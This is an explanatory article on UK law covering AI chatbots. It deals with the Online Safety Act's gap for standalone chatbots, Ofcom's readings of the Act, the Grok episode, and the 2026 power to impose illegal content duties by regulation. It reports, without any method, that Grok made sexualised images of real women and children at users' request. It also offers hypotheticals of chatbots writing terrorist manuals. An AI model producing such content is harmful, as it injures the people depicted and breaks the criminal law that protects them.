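# UK illegal content duties for AI chatbots: the legislative route and Ofcom's enforcement

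## What the Online Safety Act covers and why some chatbots fell outside it

The *Online Safety Act 2023* is the United Kingdom's main law on illegal and harmful material online, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. As of December 2026, the Act covers some AI chatbots but not others, depending on how they work. Since April 2026, ministers have had the power to extend the Act's illegal content rules to the rest, but companies have no duties under that power until a minister makes regulations.

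Chatbots are widely used in the UK, more by children than by adults. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) put the adult figure at two thirds and reported that both groups use chatbots for companionship. These figures include chatbots the Act already covers, so they do not measure how many people use one that falls outside it.

### An Act about kinds of service

The Act covers three kinds of internet service rather than particular technologies. A user-to-user service is one on which users can come across content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared, such as a social network, forum or dating app. A search service is, or includes, a search engine. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) describes it as a service that lets people search more than one website or database. The third kind publishes pornography itself, as opposed to hosting what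 its users post. A company whose service fits two of these descriptions must meet the duties for both, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

The Act can apply to companies based outside the UK. A user-to-user or search service has the necessary link with the UK if it has a significant number of users there or if UK users are a target market. A service that people in the UK can use also qualifies if there are reasonable grounds to think its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them.

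A company's duties under the Act, including those of a chatbot provider, depend on the kind of service it runs. Part 3 imposes duties of care, including the illegal content duties, on user-to-user and search services. Part 5 requires publishers of pornography to use highly effective age checks to keep children out. A pornography publisher that runs neither a user-to-user service nor a search service therefore has to check ages but owes no illegal content duties.

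### What the duties require, and what Ofcom does with them

The Act became law in October 2023 and has come into effect in stages. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) says the illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027. The illegal content duties require providers to assess the risk that illegal content will appear on their services, take proportionate steps to prevent this, remove any that appears, and handle users' reports and complaints.

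Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list recommended measures for meeting the Act's duties. A provider that follows the relevant measures counts as having met the duty. The codes keep changing. On 16 November 2026, the online safety minister, Ian Murray, laid amendments to four of them before Parliament, along with a new code on technology that proactively searches for illegal material. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) describes the recommended measures, including "hash matching", which compares content on a service with a database of known illegal material.

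These duties concern a company's systems. Ofcom does not decide whether a given post is lawful or order companies to take down particular posts or accounts. A person who finds illegal material has to report it to the service. If that fails, they can complain to Ofcom, but as Woodhouse explains, Ofcom cannot resolve the complaint and can only use it as evidence of whether the service is doing enough to protect its users.

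The Act's designers chose this approach deliberately. Sir Jeremy Wright, the secretary of state responsible when the government published its first plans for the law, recalled the choice at a House of Lords hearing on 3 November 2026. The transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), is uncorrected, meaning that witnesses had not yet had the chance to amend it. Wright said ministers could have drawn up a list of dos and don'ts for platforms or imposed a general duty of care. He preferred the duty of care because a list in this field goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. Lorna Woods, an internet law professor whose work lay behind the idea, added that companies control how they design their services, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the results.

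As Wright argued, a duty to assess and reduce risk can cover a new kind of harm without any change to the wording. But the Act also lists the services that owe the duty, and that list can go out of date just as badly as a list of rules. Woods came close to this point at the same hearing when she said that the Act looks at a particular segment of the market. Chatbots arrived in large numbers after Parliament had defined that segment.

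### Illegal content and priority offences

"Illegal content" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in everyday speech. Under section 59, it means words, images, speech or sounds that amount to a "relevant offence". Content amounts to an offence if using, possessing, viewing or publishing it is a crime, whether or not anyone did any of these things in the UK.

The most serious relevant offences are the priority offences, which Parliament listed in three schedules to the Act. Schedule 5 covers terrorism, Schedule 6 covers child sexual exploitation and abuse, and Schedule 7 covers a wide range of other offences, including assisting suicide, threats to kill, harassment, stalking, and drugs, weapons and immigration offences. Companies must take proactive measures against priority offences rather than wait for someone to report the content.

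Other crimes count as relevant offences only if the victim, or intended victim, is an individual and the offence comes from legislation. Even then, infringing intellectual property rights and offences about the safety of goods do not count.

Much of what worries people about chatbots is not illegal content under this definition. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice, or encourages a lonely teenager to spend every evening talking to it, may do real damage without anything in the conversation amounting to an offence. The Act has separate duties to protect children from harmful but lawful content, but these are also in Part 3 and so apply only to user-to-user and search services.

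Section 59(12) provides that content from "a bot or other automated tool" can amount to an offence, so Parliament had machine-made content in mind in 2023. But for user-to-user services, section 59(14) limits illegal content to user-generated content.

### The gap

A standalone chatbot answers only from its own model, with no live web search and no way for users to share anything with one another. If a user asks it for a terrorist manual of a kind that is a crime to possess, and it writes one, the text amounts to an offence even though a machine wrote it. But the text is not user-generated content, because no other user of the service can come across it, and it is not search content, because the chatbot consulted no websites or databases. The company behind the chatbot therefore has no duty under the Act to assess the risk of such an answer, prevent it or accept complaints about it. If the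 user pastes the manual into a social network, the network has to deal with it as it would if a person had written it.

In an explainer published on 18 December 2025, before the scandal that made this a political issue, Ofcom said that a chatbot is not regulated if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Lawyers have tended to define the loophole by the same three conditions, as the law firm Osborne Clarke does in *Online Safety*. The gap is a little wider for illegal content, because a standalone chatbot that can produce pornography is covered only for age checks. Ofcom (2026), in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act*, confirmed that one-to-one chatbot content of this kind can fall under Part 5 of the Act while remaining outside Part 3, which contains the illegal content duties.

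People who use chatbots that fall outside the Act are still subject to the criminal law. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime, whether or not a computer made them, and so is sharing an intimate image of anyone without their consent. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such an intimate image, or ask for one, without that person's consent. The police can pursue the person who made the request, but the Act places no duty on the company whose chatbot carried it out if that chatbot is outside its scope.

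### Grok and the promise of February 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a separate service and through an account on the social network X that replies to posts. In early January 2026 reports spread that users were getting the Grok account to make sexualised images of real people, mostly women, and of children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, then opened a formal investigation on 12 January (*Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). Three days later X said it had taken measures to stop the account from making intimate images of people. The investigation continued, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October.

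Ofcom could investigate X because X is a user-to-user service and the images were circulating among its users. On 3 February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service because of the way the Act relates to chatbots. It was considering a case against xAI, but only over age checks for pornography. The law therefore treated the same kind of image from the same chatbot differently depending on whether the user had reached Grok through X or through the standalone service.

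Specialists already knew about the gap before the Grok episode. Ofcom had described it a few weeks earlier, and the technology secretary had told a Commons committee that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, wrote that Ofcom had admitted to lacking the power to address the scandal. That is true of the standalone service but too strong as a description of the whole affair, since the images behind the outcry had spread on a network that the Act covered. The episode made the gap harder for ministers to ignore, because the regulator had said in public that it could not examine how a well-known chatbot made illegal images.

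On 16 February the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, promised to close the loophole. The UK government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026) committed ministers to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties". DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reported that he blamed the loophole on legislation struggling to keep up with the speed of technology.

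The promise covered every chatbot provider, with no exception for small companies or low-risk products, but it applied only to illegal content. Woods told Yan that this limit was partly a result of the government's choice to amend the Crime and Policing Bill, because a new rule on chatbots would have to concern illegal activity to fit within that bill. Problems with chatbots extend to mental health and addiction, so she expected "a partial solution". Ministers also promised to consult separately on restricting children's use of chatbots.

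The press release's headline promise was to force providers to comply, but the notes at its foot said that the amendment would "allow the government to require" chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content. So from the first day, the government was planning to ask Parliament for a power to impose the duties later.

That distinction comes from the two ways of making law in the UK. Primary legislation means an Act of Parliament, which both Houses debate as a bill and can amend line by line. Secondary legislation, usually regulations, is law that a minister makes under a power in an existing Act. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but cannot rewrite them. Some powers let a minister use regulations to change an Act. Lawyers call these Henry VIII powers, and the new power over chatbots is one of them.

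A ministerial promise is neither kind of law, so companies don't have to act on one until a bill passes. In September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons that the government would use primary legislation to make large technology companies build protections for children into phones and tablets. She also said that ministers would reconsider whether a law was needed if the companies acted first (Nandy, 2026, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*).

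The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026, and section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted the promised power over chatbots into the Online Safety Act as section 216A. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) correctly reported that day that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope", since this had not yet happened. Osborne Clarke still described the loophole as current after the bill had passed. In November, Murray named user-to-user services and search services when he told Parliament who owes duties under the Act.

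## How to tell whether a chatbot is already covered

The Act has no separate category for chatbots, so a provider has to compare its product's features with the Act's definitions. In most cases, it is enough to check whether the service has links with the UK, whether users can encounter what other users make or share, whether it searches more than one website or database, whether it publishes pornography, and whether an exemption applies.

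Ofcom has explained several times how it reads the Act on these points. It first did so in November 2024, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). The letter followed the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and people's use of a chatbot platform to create imitations of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. It is more detailed than Ofcom's explainer of 18 December 2025, which refers readers back to it. Ofcom added further detail in its statement of 3 February 2026 on the Grok case. These documents give Ofcom's interpretation of the Act and are not law.

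### Does the service have links with the UK?

A user-to-user or search service needs only one of the UK links described earlier: user numbers, target market or risk of harm. The first requires a "significant number" of UK users, which Parliament did not define. Ofcom expects providers to be able to explain their judgement, especially if they conclude that they have too few UK users. Ofcom considers how a company designs and promotes its service, and where its revenue comes from, when deciding whether the UK is a target market. Anyone using the service in the UK counts as a user, registered or not, except the provider's staff and contractors when they are working for it.

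The answer is obvious for a well-known assistant, but the question matters more for a small companion or character site run from abroad. Such a site can qualify through the risk of harm alone, but only if it is a user-to-user or search service and the risk comes from user-generated content or search content. A service that only publishes pornography qualifies only if it has a significant number of UK users or the UK is a target market.

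A service has duties under the Act only if it has a UK link. The link isn't enough by itself, because the duties also depend on what the service does.

### Can users encounter what other users make or share?

Under section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service is user-to-user if content that one user generates, uploads or shares there "may be encountered by another user, or other users, of the service". The word "may" means that a function that allows sharing is enough, even if nobody uses it. User-shared content can also be any proportion of the service's content, however small. The law firm Winston Taylor adds in *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) that the person who made the content need not have meant others to see it, and gives the example of Meta making public people's conversations with its AI.

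Ofcom said in its letter that a service meets the definition of user-to-user if people can share the chatbot's text, images or videos with other users, talk to the chatbot together in a group chat, or build their own chatbots and make them available to others, for example through a library of characters. This applies whether the chatbot is the whole service or a small part of a social network.

Ofcom did not discuss links for sharing a conversation. A link that opens the conversation on the chatbot's website probably meets the definition, since the person who opens it counts as a user even without registering. Copying an answer into an email probably does not, because the recipient reads it without using the chatbot service.

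If the answer is yes and no exemption applies, the provider owes the Part 3 duties, including the illegal content duties. But for a user-to-user service, those duties cover only user-generated content, so they may not apply to every answer its chatbot gives.

### Does it search more than one website or database?

Section 229 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a search engine to include anything that "enables a person to search some websites or databases", but excludes a service that searches just one. A shop's help bot that searches only the shop's own website is therefore not a search engine, while an assistant that fetches pages from across the web is.

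Ofcom's reading of "search service" includes AI tools that change or add to the results of an existing search engine, and separate tools that provide "live" internet results. Ofcom gives the example of a chatbot that answers a health question with results from health advice websites and patient forums. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, repeated this reading in a parliamentary answer on 22 December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Live results matter because a model answering from its training does not search the web pages it learned from.

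If the answer is yes, the provider owes the Part 3 duties for search services. If people can also share content with one another, the product is usually a "combined service" under the Act, and the provider owes both sets of duties.

An assistant that gets its results from another company's search engine is harder to classify. Under section 229, a service "includes" a search engine only if whoever controls the engine also controls the rest of the service. Winston Taylor sees it as a largely open question whether such assistants control the search function or merely use someone else's.

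An assistant that buys in its search results may still be covered by the Act. The Act describes a search engine's operations as enabling users to make search requests and generating responses to them, and the assistant's own provider may well do both. Ofcom also counts Ecosia and DuckDuckGo as search services, although it says they rely mainly on a larger company's index. But neither point was made with chatbots in mind, so it remains uncertain whether such an assistant is covered.

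### Does it publish pornography?

Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornography that a provider publishes or displays, including through an automated tool it makes available. It expressly includes material that such a tool generates from a user's prompt and that is "only visible or audible to that user", so, unlike the user-to-user definition, it doesn't require content to be shared between users.

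Part 5 does not cover pornography that consists only of text, so a companion chatbot can write explicit sexual scenes without its provider having to check users' ages under Part 5. Ofcom often says in shorthand that a chatbot is outside the Act only if, among other things, it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom is more exact in one place in its December 2025 explainer, where it refers to pornographic "images, video or audio".

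A provider within Part 5 must use age checks that are highly effective at telling whether a user is a child. Asking people to declare their own age does not count. The provider must also keep a written record of its methods and publish a summary. These duties have been in force since January 2025.

### Does an exemption apply?

Schedule 1 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* exempts some user-to-user and search services, and several of the exemptions matter for chatbots.

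One exemption applies where users can communicate only by commenting on, liking or rating content that the provider publishes, including content published through an automated tool. A button for rating a chatbot's answers should therefore not bring the chatbot within the Act. The exemption does not apply if the service also publishes pornography covered by Part 5 and has the necessary UK link.

A workplace tool is exempt if the business itself provides it and only a closed group, such as staff and contractors, can use it. An assistant bought from an AI company may not qualify, because the business may not count as its provider. The provider of a user-to-user service is whoever controls who can use it, which could be the business. The provider of a search service is whoever controls the search engine's operations, which is more likely to be the AI company.

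Public authorities are exempt when they offer a service purely to carry out public functions, and many schools and childcare providers are exempt for services they offer for education or childcare. A school's own chatbot could therefore be exempt, but a commercial assistant would not be exempt just because pupils use it for homework.

An exemption can cover a whole service or only part of it. The provider has no duties under the Act for whatever is exempt, but the Act still applies to the rest of the service.

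### Five cases

The easiest case to judge is a companion app with no web search and no way to share. CMS's *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns* (2025) cites Replika as an app the Act may not cover, because its users talk to an AI companion, not to each other. Winston Taylor agrees that this makes Replika different from a user-to-user service, and compares it to a game in which players never meet. Letting a customer choose the companion's personality doesn't change this if nobody else can talk to it. Unless the app produces pornographic images, video or audio, its provider owes no duties under the Act.

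An image generator that produces pornography must check users' ages under Part 5. If it has no gallery, other sharing feature or web search, its provider owes no illegal content duties. If an adult passed the age check and asked for a sexual image of a child, the Act would not require the provider to stop the tool from making it, though making it could still be a crime. Adding a public gallery of users' images would make the generator a user-to-user service, and its provider would then owe illegal content duties for the images users post there.

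Ofcom considers a general assistant with live web search to be a search service. Cody Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, names ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as chatbots that can search the web. But in February 2026 Ofcom said that images and videos a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally outside the Act, unless they are pornographic or users can share them. The same reasoning applies to text. A terrorist manual that the assistant finds online and shows to the user is search content, but one it writes without searching is not.

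Lawyers disagree about how much of a search-based answer counts. The Act defines search results as content presented to a user in response to a search request "made by the user". Winston Taylor notes that this definition is not limited to copies of other people's material, so it could include a summary in the chatbot's own words. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026) argues more narrowly that the duties cover at most what the chatbot finds by searching, and perhaps not even that if the chatbot runs the search on the user's behalf. In its health example, Ofcom assumes that searches of this kind do count, but it does not settle whether sentences the model adds from its own training count too.

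A platform that lets people publish the characters they build is a user-to-user service. Character.AI is the best-known example. Any picture or description that a creator puts on a character's public page is user-generated content, because other users can see it. It is much less certain whether the character's replies in a private conversation are also user-generated content.

When Grok posts inside X, it is also part of a user-to-user service, because X would be one even without Grok. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) concluded that the chatbot was "clearly in scope", because people could post its output on X or see it there. Ofcom is investigating X under the duties for user-to-user services, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). X clearly has duties, but lawyers have questioned whether those duties extend to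 everything a provider's own chatbot posts.

### Whose content is a chatbot's answer?

Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* leaves doubt about whether a chatbot is covered. User-generated content includes anything made with an automated tool "applied by the user". A bot can also count as a user, but only if it interacts with user-generated content and the provider does not control it. Winston Taylor concludes that posts by a provider's own bot, like posts from accounts run by its staff, are not user-generated content. If so, a provider might have to consider the bot in its risk assessment but not have to remove the bot's posts.

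Suppose someone on X asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, and the Grok account posts the result as a reply. If the person who asked was applying a tool, the image is that person's content and X has to deal with it. If the image is a post by the provider's bot, it may fall outside the duties until a user shares it. The first reading seems stronger when someone has instructed the bot than when the bot posts unprompted. Winston Taylor itself says that the phrase about tools depends on who applies the tool, not who controls it. There is also a question of whether X's provider controls Grok, because Grok comes from xAI while X Internet Unlimited Company provides X.

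In a note to its February statement, Ofcom said that AI-generated content falls under Part 3 only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or through search results. That covers Grok images that people shared on X. This test does not directly settle whether an image is covered when the provider's bot has posted it and no user has shared it.

In its 2024 letter, Ofcom said that any text, images or videos created by user-made chatbot characters are user-generated content. Rei-Anderson calls that reading questionable for one-to-one chats, because content is user-generated only if another user may encounter it, and nobody else can see these chats.

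Whether Ofcom or Rei-Anderson is right depends largely on who generates the character's reply. If the character's creator generates it, using the chatbot as a tool, the person chatting is "another user" and Ofcom is right. Rei-Anderson is right if the reply is generated by the person chatting or by the platform's own model, because no other user can see it. Ofcom did not explain in its letter which view it took. The letter is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's February note, under which one-to-one exchanges with a chatbot fall outside Part 3 unless they involve search or sharing, with no exception for characters built by other users.

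Ofcom has acknowledged some of this uncertainty. Mark Bunting, one of its online safety directors, told MPs in April 2025 that the legal position was "not entirely clear" in places. He thought the Act covered character services in some circumstances but probably did not cover merely chatting with a chatbot. The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns* also reported that Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, had complained that Ofcom repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties.

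Ofcom later answered part of that complaint by identifying which features bring a chatbot within the Act. But Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs in November 2025 that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025)). In February 2026 another Ofcom director, Andrew Breeze, described AI chatbots and image generators as new activities that did not fall squarely within its online safety remit (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), uncorrected transcript).

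### How one feature can change the answer

A provider can bring its chatbot within the Act, or take it out, without changing the model. If a companion app adds a button that lets users share conversations with one another, it becomes a user-to-user service as soon as the button is available. If it removes the button and has no other relevant feature, it stops being one. Adding or removing web search similarly affects whether an assistant is a search service.

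These features can be a poor guide to danger. Two apps might use the same model and give the same illegal instructions in private, yet only the one with a share button would have illegal content duties. Even those duties might not cover conversations that users could not share. Section 216A defines an AI service more broadly, as any service with a part that can generate AI content, but the definition imposes no duties until ministers make regulations.

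The Act can cover only part of a product, so describing the whole product as inside or outside it is risky. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reported that Ofcom had confirmed the standalone Grok service had no user-to-user or search element and so fell outside the Act. Ofcom's February statement was narrower because it left open a case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

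## Why ministers took a power to make regulations instead of writing the duties into an Act

Ministers asked for a power because they had promised duties before working out what those duties would require or which chatbots they would cover. When Keir Starmer made the promise on 16 February 2026, the Crime and Policing Bill had already passed the House of Commons and was well advanced in the Lords. The government published its clause two weeks later. A power could go into the Bill before ministers had settled the details of the duties.

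Parliament considered two alternatives, both proposed by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (independent) peer who campaigns for children's safety online. The first was to write duties into the Bill itself, so that they would bind companies as soon as that part of the new Act came into force. The second was to make supplying an unsafe chatbot a crime, which would leave enforcement to police, prosecutors and courts instead of Ofcom.

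### Kidron's first amendments

Kidron's amendment 266, which the Lords debated on 27 November 2025, would have created a statutory duty for any online service, including a generative AI model, to assess the risk of people using it to make images of child sexual abuse. A company that found such a risk would have had to agree on steps to reduce it, with Ofcom if the Online Safety Act covered the company or with the National Crime Agency if it did not. The agency could have fined a company that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reproduces the text from Hansard. The amendment would have covered standalone chatbots without changing the Online Safety Act's definitions, but only for one type of crime.

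Amendments 479 and 480 dealt with chatbots more generally. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in the Lords, said that many chatbots were already within the Act. Viscount Colville, who had signed both amendments, then pressed him on Replika, a service he said the Act might not cover. Hanson promised only to consider the comments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

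Hanson's main objection, according to Parallel Parliament, was that the amendments risked legal uncertainty by duplicating parts of the Online Safety Act. This objection was weak for standalone chatbots, because their providers had no illegal content duties to duplicate. He also argued, more convincingly, that the amendments did not fit Ofcom's approach to enforcement, which is to rely mainly on civil penalties and prosecute only where those are insufficient.

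Kidron tried again on 2 March 2026 with amendment 209, a stricter version of 266 that gave companies two working days to report a risk and 14 days to agree on what to do about it. The government tabled its own clause the same day, and Kidron said she had seen it an hour before everyone else. Hanson apologised for the delay and asked her to withdraw her amendment, saying the new clause would deal with the problem. She put it to a vote because officials had told her that the government meant to cover only chatbots, not other generative models. The Lords rejected amendment 209 by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). This was the closest Parliament came to voting on whether to put the duties in the Act, though the vote concerned only images of child sexual abuse.

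### The Lords vote for both an offence and a power

The government's clause would let a minister amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the criminal use of AI services. It is amendment 429B in the Lords voting record and 429A in some accounts, and it later became Lords amendment 367. Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explained that the clause was needed because work with Ofcom had shown that the Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services".

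By the time the Lords debated the clause on 18 March, Kidron had turned to the criminal law. Her amendment 422D would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produced certain content, including language promoting terrorism or tactics for real-world violence. It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or to release one without acting on a risk the provider had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. Parallel Parliament records the amendment and Kidron's reasons for it, one of which was that the police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue when a chatbot entraps a child.

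The Lords passed 422D by 203 votes to 148, and Conservative peers made the difference. Only 11 of them had voted for amendment 209 two weeks earlier, but UK Parliament lists 79 in favour of the offence. Kidron said she believed their party had allowed a free vote. Three Labour peers also supported her, including Lord Stevenson, who welcomed the government's clause in the same debate but did not think it went far enough (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Cass contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*, 2026).

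Later that day the Lords agreed to the government's power by 83 votes to 64. Every peer who voted for it was Labour or unaffiliated, according to UK Parliament, and Kidron voted against. Turnout was less than half that of the earlier vote. Parliament could enact both measures, and the Bill went back to the Commons containing both, although Kidron had told the House that the choice was "a binary".

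### The Commons removes the offence

The House of Commons Library (2026) counted 532 Lords amendments to the Bill, 27 of which the government had opposed in the Lords. The Commons had one day, 14 April, to consider them all, and the timetable ended the debate at 7pm (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 14th April 2026*, 2026).

MPs rejected the chatbot offences, by then Lords amendments 360 and 368 to 372, without a recorded vote and replaced them with a requirement for ministers to report to Parliament on progress towards regulations. They then accepted the power to make regulations by 247 votes to 21, in a single vote that covered about 500 Lords amendments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The Commons therefore never voted separately on the offences or the power.

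The Hansard Society, which researches how Parliament works, had warned of this a month before. England and Fox (2026) pointed out in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny* that the government had introduced the clause after the Bill had finished all its main Commons stages, so MPs could not take evidence on it or go through it line by line in committee.

On 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the offences. According to UK Parliament, they refused by 121 votes to 115, and that vote ended the dispute over the offences. The two Houses still disagreed about other parts of the Bill, and UK Parliament's *Find House of Commons votes* (2026) shows that the Commons voted again on 27 April on an unrelated amendment. The Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April.

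The final Act did not make it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces prohibited content, although Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* and Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* both say it did. The Commons rejected these offences, and the Lords then gave them up. Wiggin may have been working from the Bill as it left the Lords, because it describes a section on companies' criminal liability as lying between two chatbot measures. In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, that section follows the power and the reporting requirement, with no chatbot offence on either side. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) still described the offence as a proposal in June, although Figueiredo (2026), in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, had reported its rejection the day after the Commons vote.

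The Act does create offences for suppliers of AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as Osborne Clarke notes. Kidron told the Lords that the offence covering child sexual abuse material applied only to tools made deliberately and exclusively for that purpose, which would leave out a general assistant.

### The government's reasons for choosing a power

The Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defended the clause in their *Delegated powers memorandum* (2 March 2026). Governments publish such memorandums to justify each power a bill would give ministers.

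Ministers took the power partly to save time. It let them make regulations after a consultation "rather than waiting for another suitable bill". England and Fox doubt that regulations save much time. Writing about a similar power over children's internet access, they say that a short bill on a single subject can pass within weeks, or even days if necessary. Parliament can move that fast, but ministers would still have needed a finished policy to put in the bill. A power saves time only if ministers use it promptly, and in December 2026, seven months after Royal Assent, the duties were still not law.

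The departments also said that they did not yet have the evidence to write the detailed duties into the Bill, because they could not tell which measures would work on chatbots until they had consulted. This is probably the most candid part of the memorandum, and it explains the choice better than speed does. But it conflicts with the government's own guide to making legislation, which England and Fox quote. The guide warns against taking a power just because "there has been insufficient time for proper policy development". They argue that ministers should have consulted first and legislated afterwards. If ministers wanted to show commitment in the meantime, they could have bound themselves by law to introduce a bill.

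Another argument was that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks and so need duties designed for them. That is plausible, because a rule about taking down posts is hard to apply to a private answer that a model writes once for one person. Yet the departments also reassured Parliament that the new duties would be the same as, or similar to, those already in the Act, which weakens the case for leaving them to regulations. England and Fox ask why ministers could not then put the new duties in a bill, as they did with the original ones.

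Finally, the departments relied on the draft affirmative procedure, under which a minister cannot make the regulations until both Houses have approved a draft. Kidron therefore overstated the problem when she told the Lords that Parliament would have "no oversight" of them. But Parliament cannot amend regulations, so peers who disliked one exemption could remove it only by rejecting every duty in the same regulations.

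Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats, wanted ministers to commit to the equivalent of the super-affirmative procedure, which gives Parliament time to comment on a draft before voting on a final version. Lord Russell, a crossbencher who had served on the committee that examines secondary legislation, called the quality of much of it "lamentable". He said departments often sent it to Parliament without any assessment of its likely effects (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

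The memorandum is more cautious than Starmer's promise, which covered every chatbot provider. The departments said that ministers would make regulations "if the evidence supports this course of action", and that the regulations might exempt some services or apply only above a threshold.

### Why ministers opposed a criminal offence

The memorandum did not cover Kidron's offence, but Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, addressed it in a Commons speech on 14 April, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. She said that regulation was more effective and proportionate than the criminal law for dealing with the risks of chatbots. She added that the Online Safety Act applies to companies abroad, which matters because many providers are international.

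Lord Davies of Gower, for the Conservatives, had already asked whether the engineer who built the chatbot, the employee who released it or the chief executive would go to prison, and whether Apple would commit a crime by listing the app in its store. The offence covered anyone who created, supplied or made available a chatbot that "produces" the listed content, and did not say that the person had to intend this or even know about it. Read literally, the wording could have made a developer a criminal for one bad answer from a general assistant. Kidron said she was willing to work with both sides to improve the text, so the faults may have been more in the drafting than in the idea.

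Jones also argued that Kidron's amendments covered too little. They defined a chatbot as a system designed to mimic a human or human conversation, which Jones said would miss image generators and AI toys. She told MPs that the government's amendment in lieu covered these, but that amendment only required a progress report. The wide scope came from the regulation-making power, which would benefit nobody until ministers used it.

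### Objections to the power

Davies disliked the government's clause even more than Kidron's. He called it "the Henry VIII power to end all Henry VIII powers", because it let a minister rewrite almost any part of the Online Safety Act. The departments accepted that it was a Henry VIII power. Davies pointed out that later governments would inherit it, and suggested that a Reform government might use it to remove all regulation of AI.

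The departments answered that ministers could use the power only to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content or from the criminal use of AI services. This addresses Davies's example fairly well, since a minister would struggle to show that scrapping protections reduced that risk, and a court can strike down regulations that exceed the power. It is a weaker answer to England and Fox, who worried that regulations within that purpose could still create new crimes, impose fees or give ministers further powers. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had noted that new offences might target people who use AI tools as well as the companies that provide them.

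Judges can strike down regulations but not an Act of Parliament, so a company could go to court to challenge duties made by regulations. England and Fox argue that even the threat of a case can cause delay, which would use up some of the time ministers hoped to save.

Kidron objected to the clause's scope because it did not define a chatbot. It covered AI services in general, and officials had told her they planned to narrow the scope in the regulations. She described the clause as "limitless in wording but uncertain in application". Jones treated the breadth as an advantage because it would let ministers include image generators and future products. A broad power does let ministers cover many services, but a company reading the clause in April 2026 could not have known whether the regulations would apply to it.

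The clause also set no date by which ministers had to make regulations. The government's concession was the progress report, and the deadline of the end of 2026 applies only to that report. Kidron told the Lords on 16 April that she had met with "process, not action" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). She was also disappointed that ministers had agreed to meet her only after tabling the concession.

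She said in the same debate that the government's regulations would offer neither enforcement nor redress. But the departments had said that regulations could give Ofcom enforcement functions over AI services, which the Act allows but doesn't require. Her point about redress is harder to answer, because Ofcom cannot resolve individual complaints and the clause did not give parents another way to seek redress.

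Clement-Jones complained on the same day, according to Parallel Parliament, that the government had abandoned the principle of making senior managers liable. Hanson did not answer him directly, but said the two sides disagreed about which approach would be most effective and enforceable in practice. Figueiredo reported that MPs had backed criminal liability for senior technology executives whose companies fail to comply with online safety enforcement, but this concerned the removal of intimate images, not chatbots.

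The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also has a section on senior managers. It makes a company guilty of a crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, but it does not make managers answerable for what their company's chatbot produces.

### Is illegal content too narrow a target?

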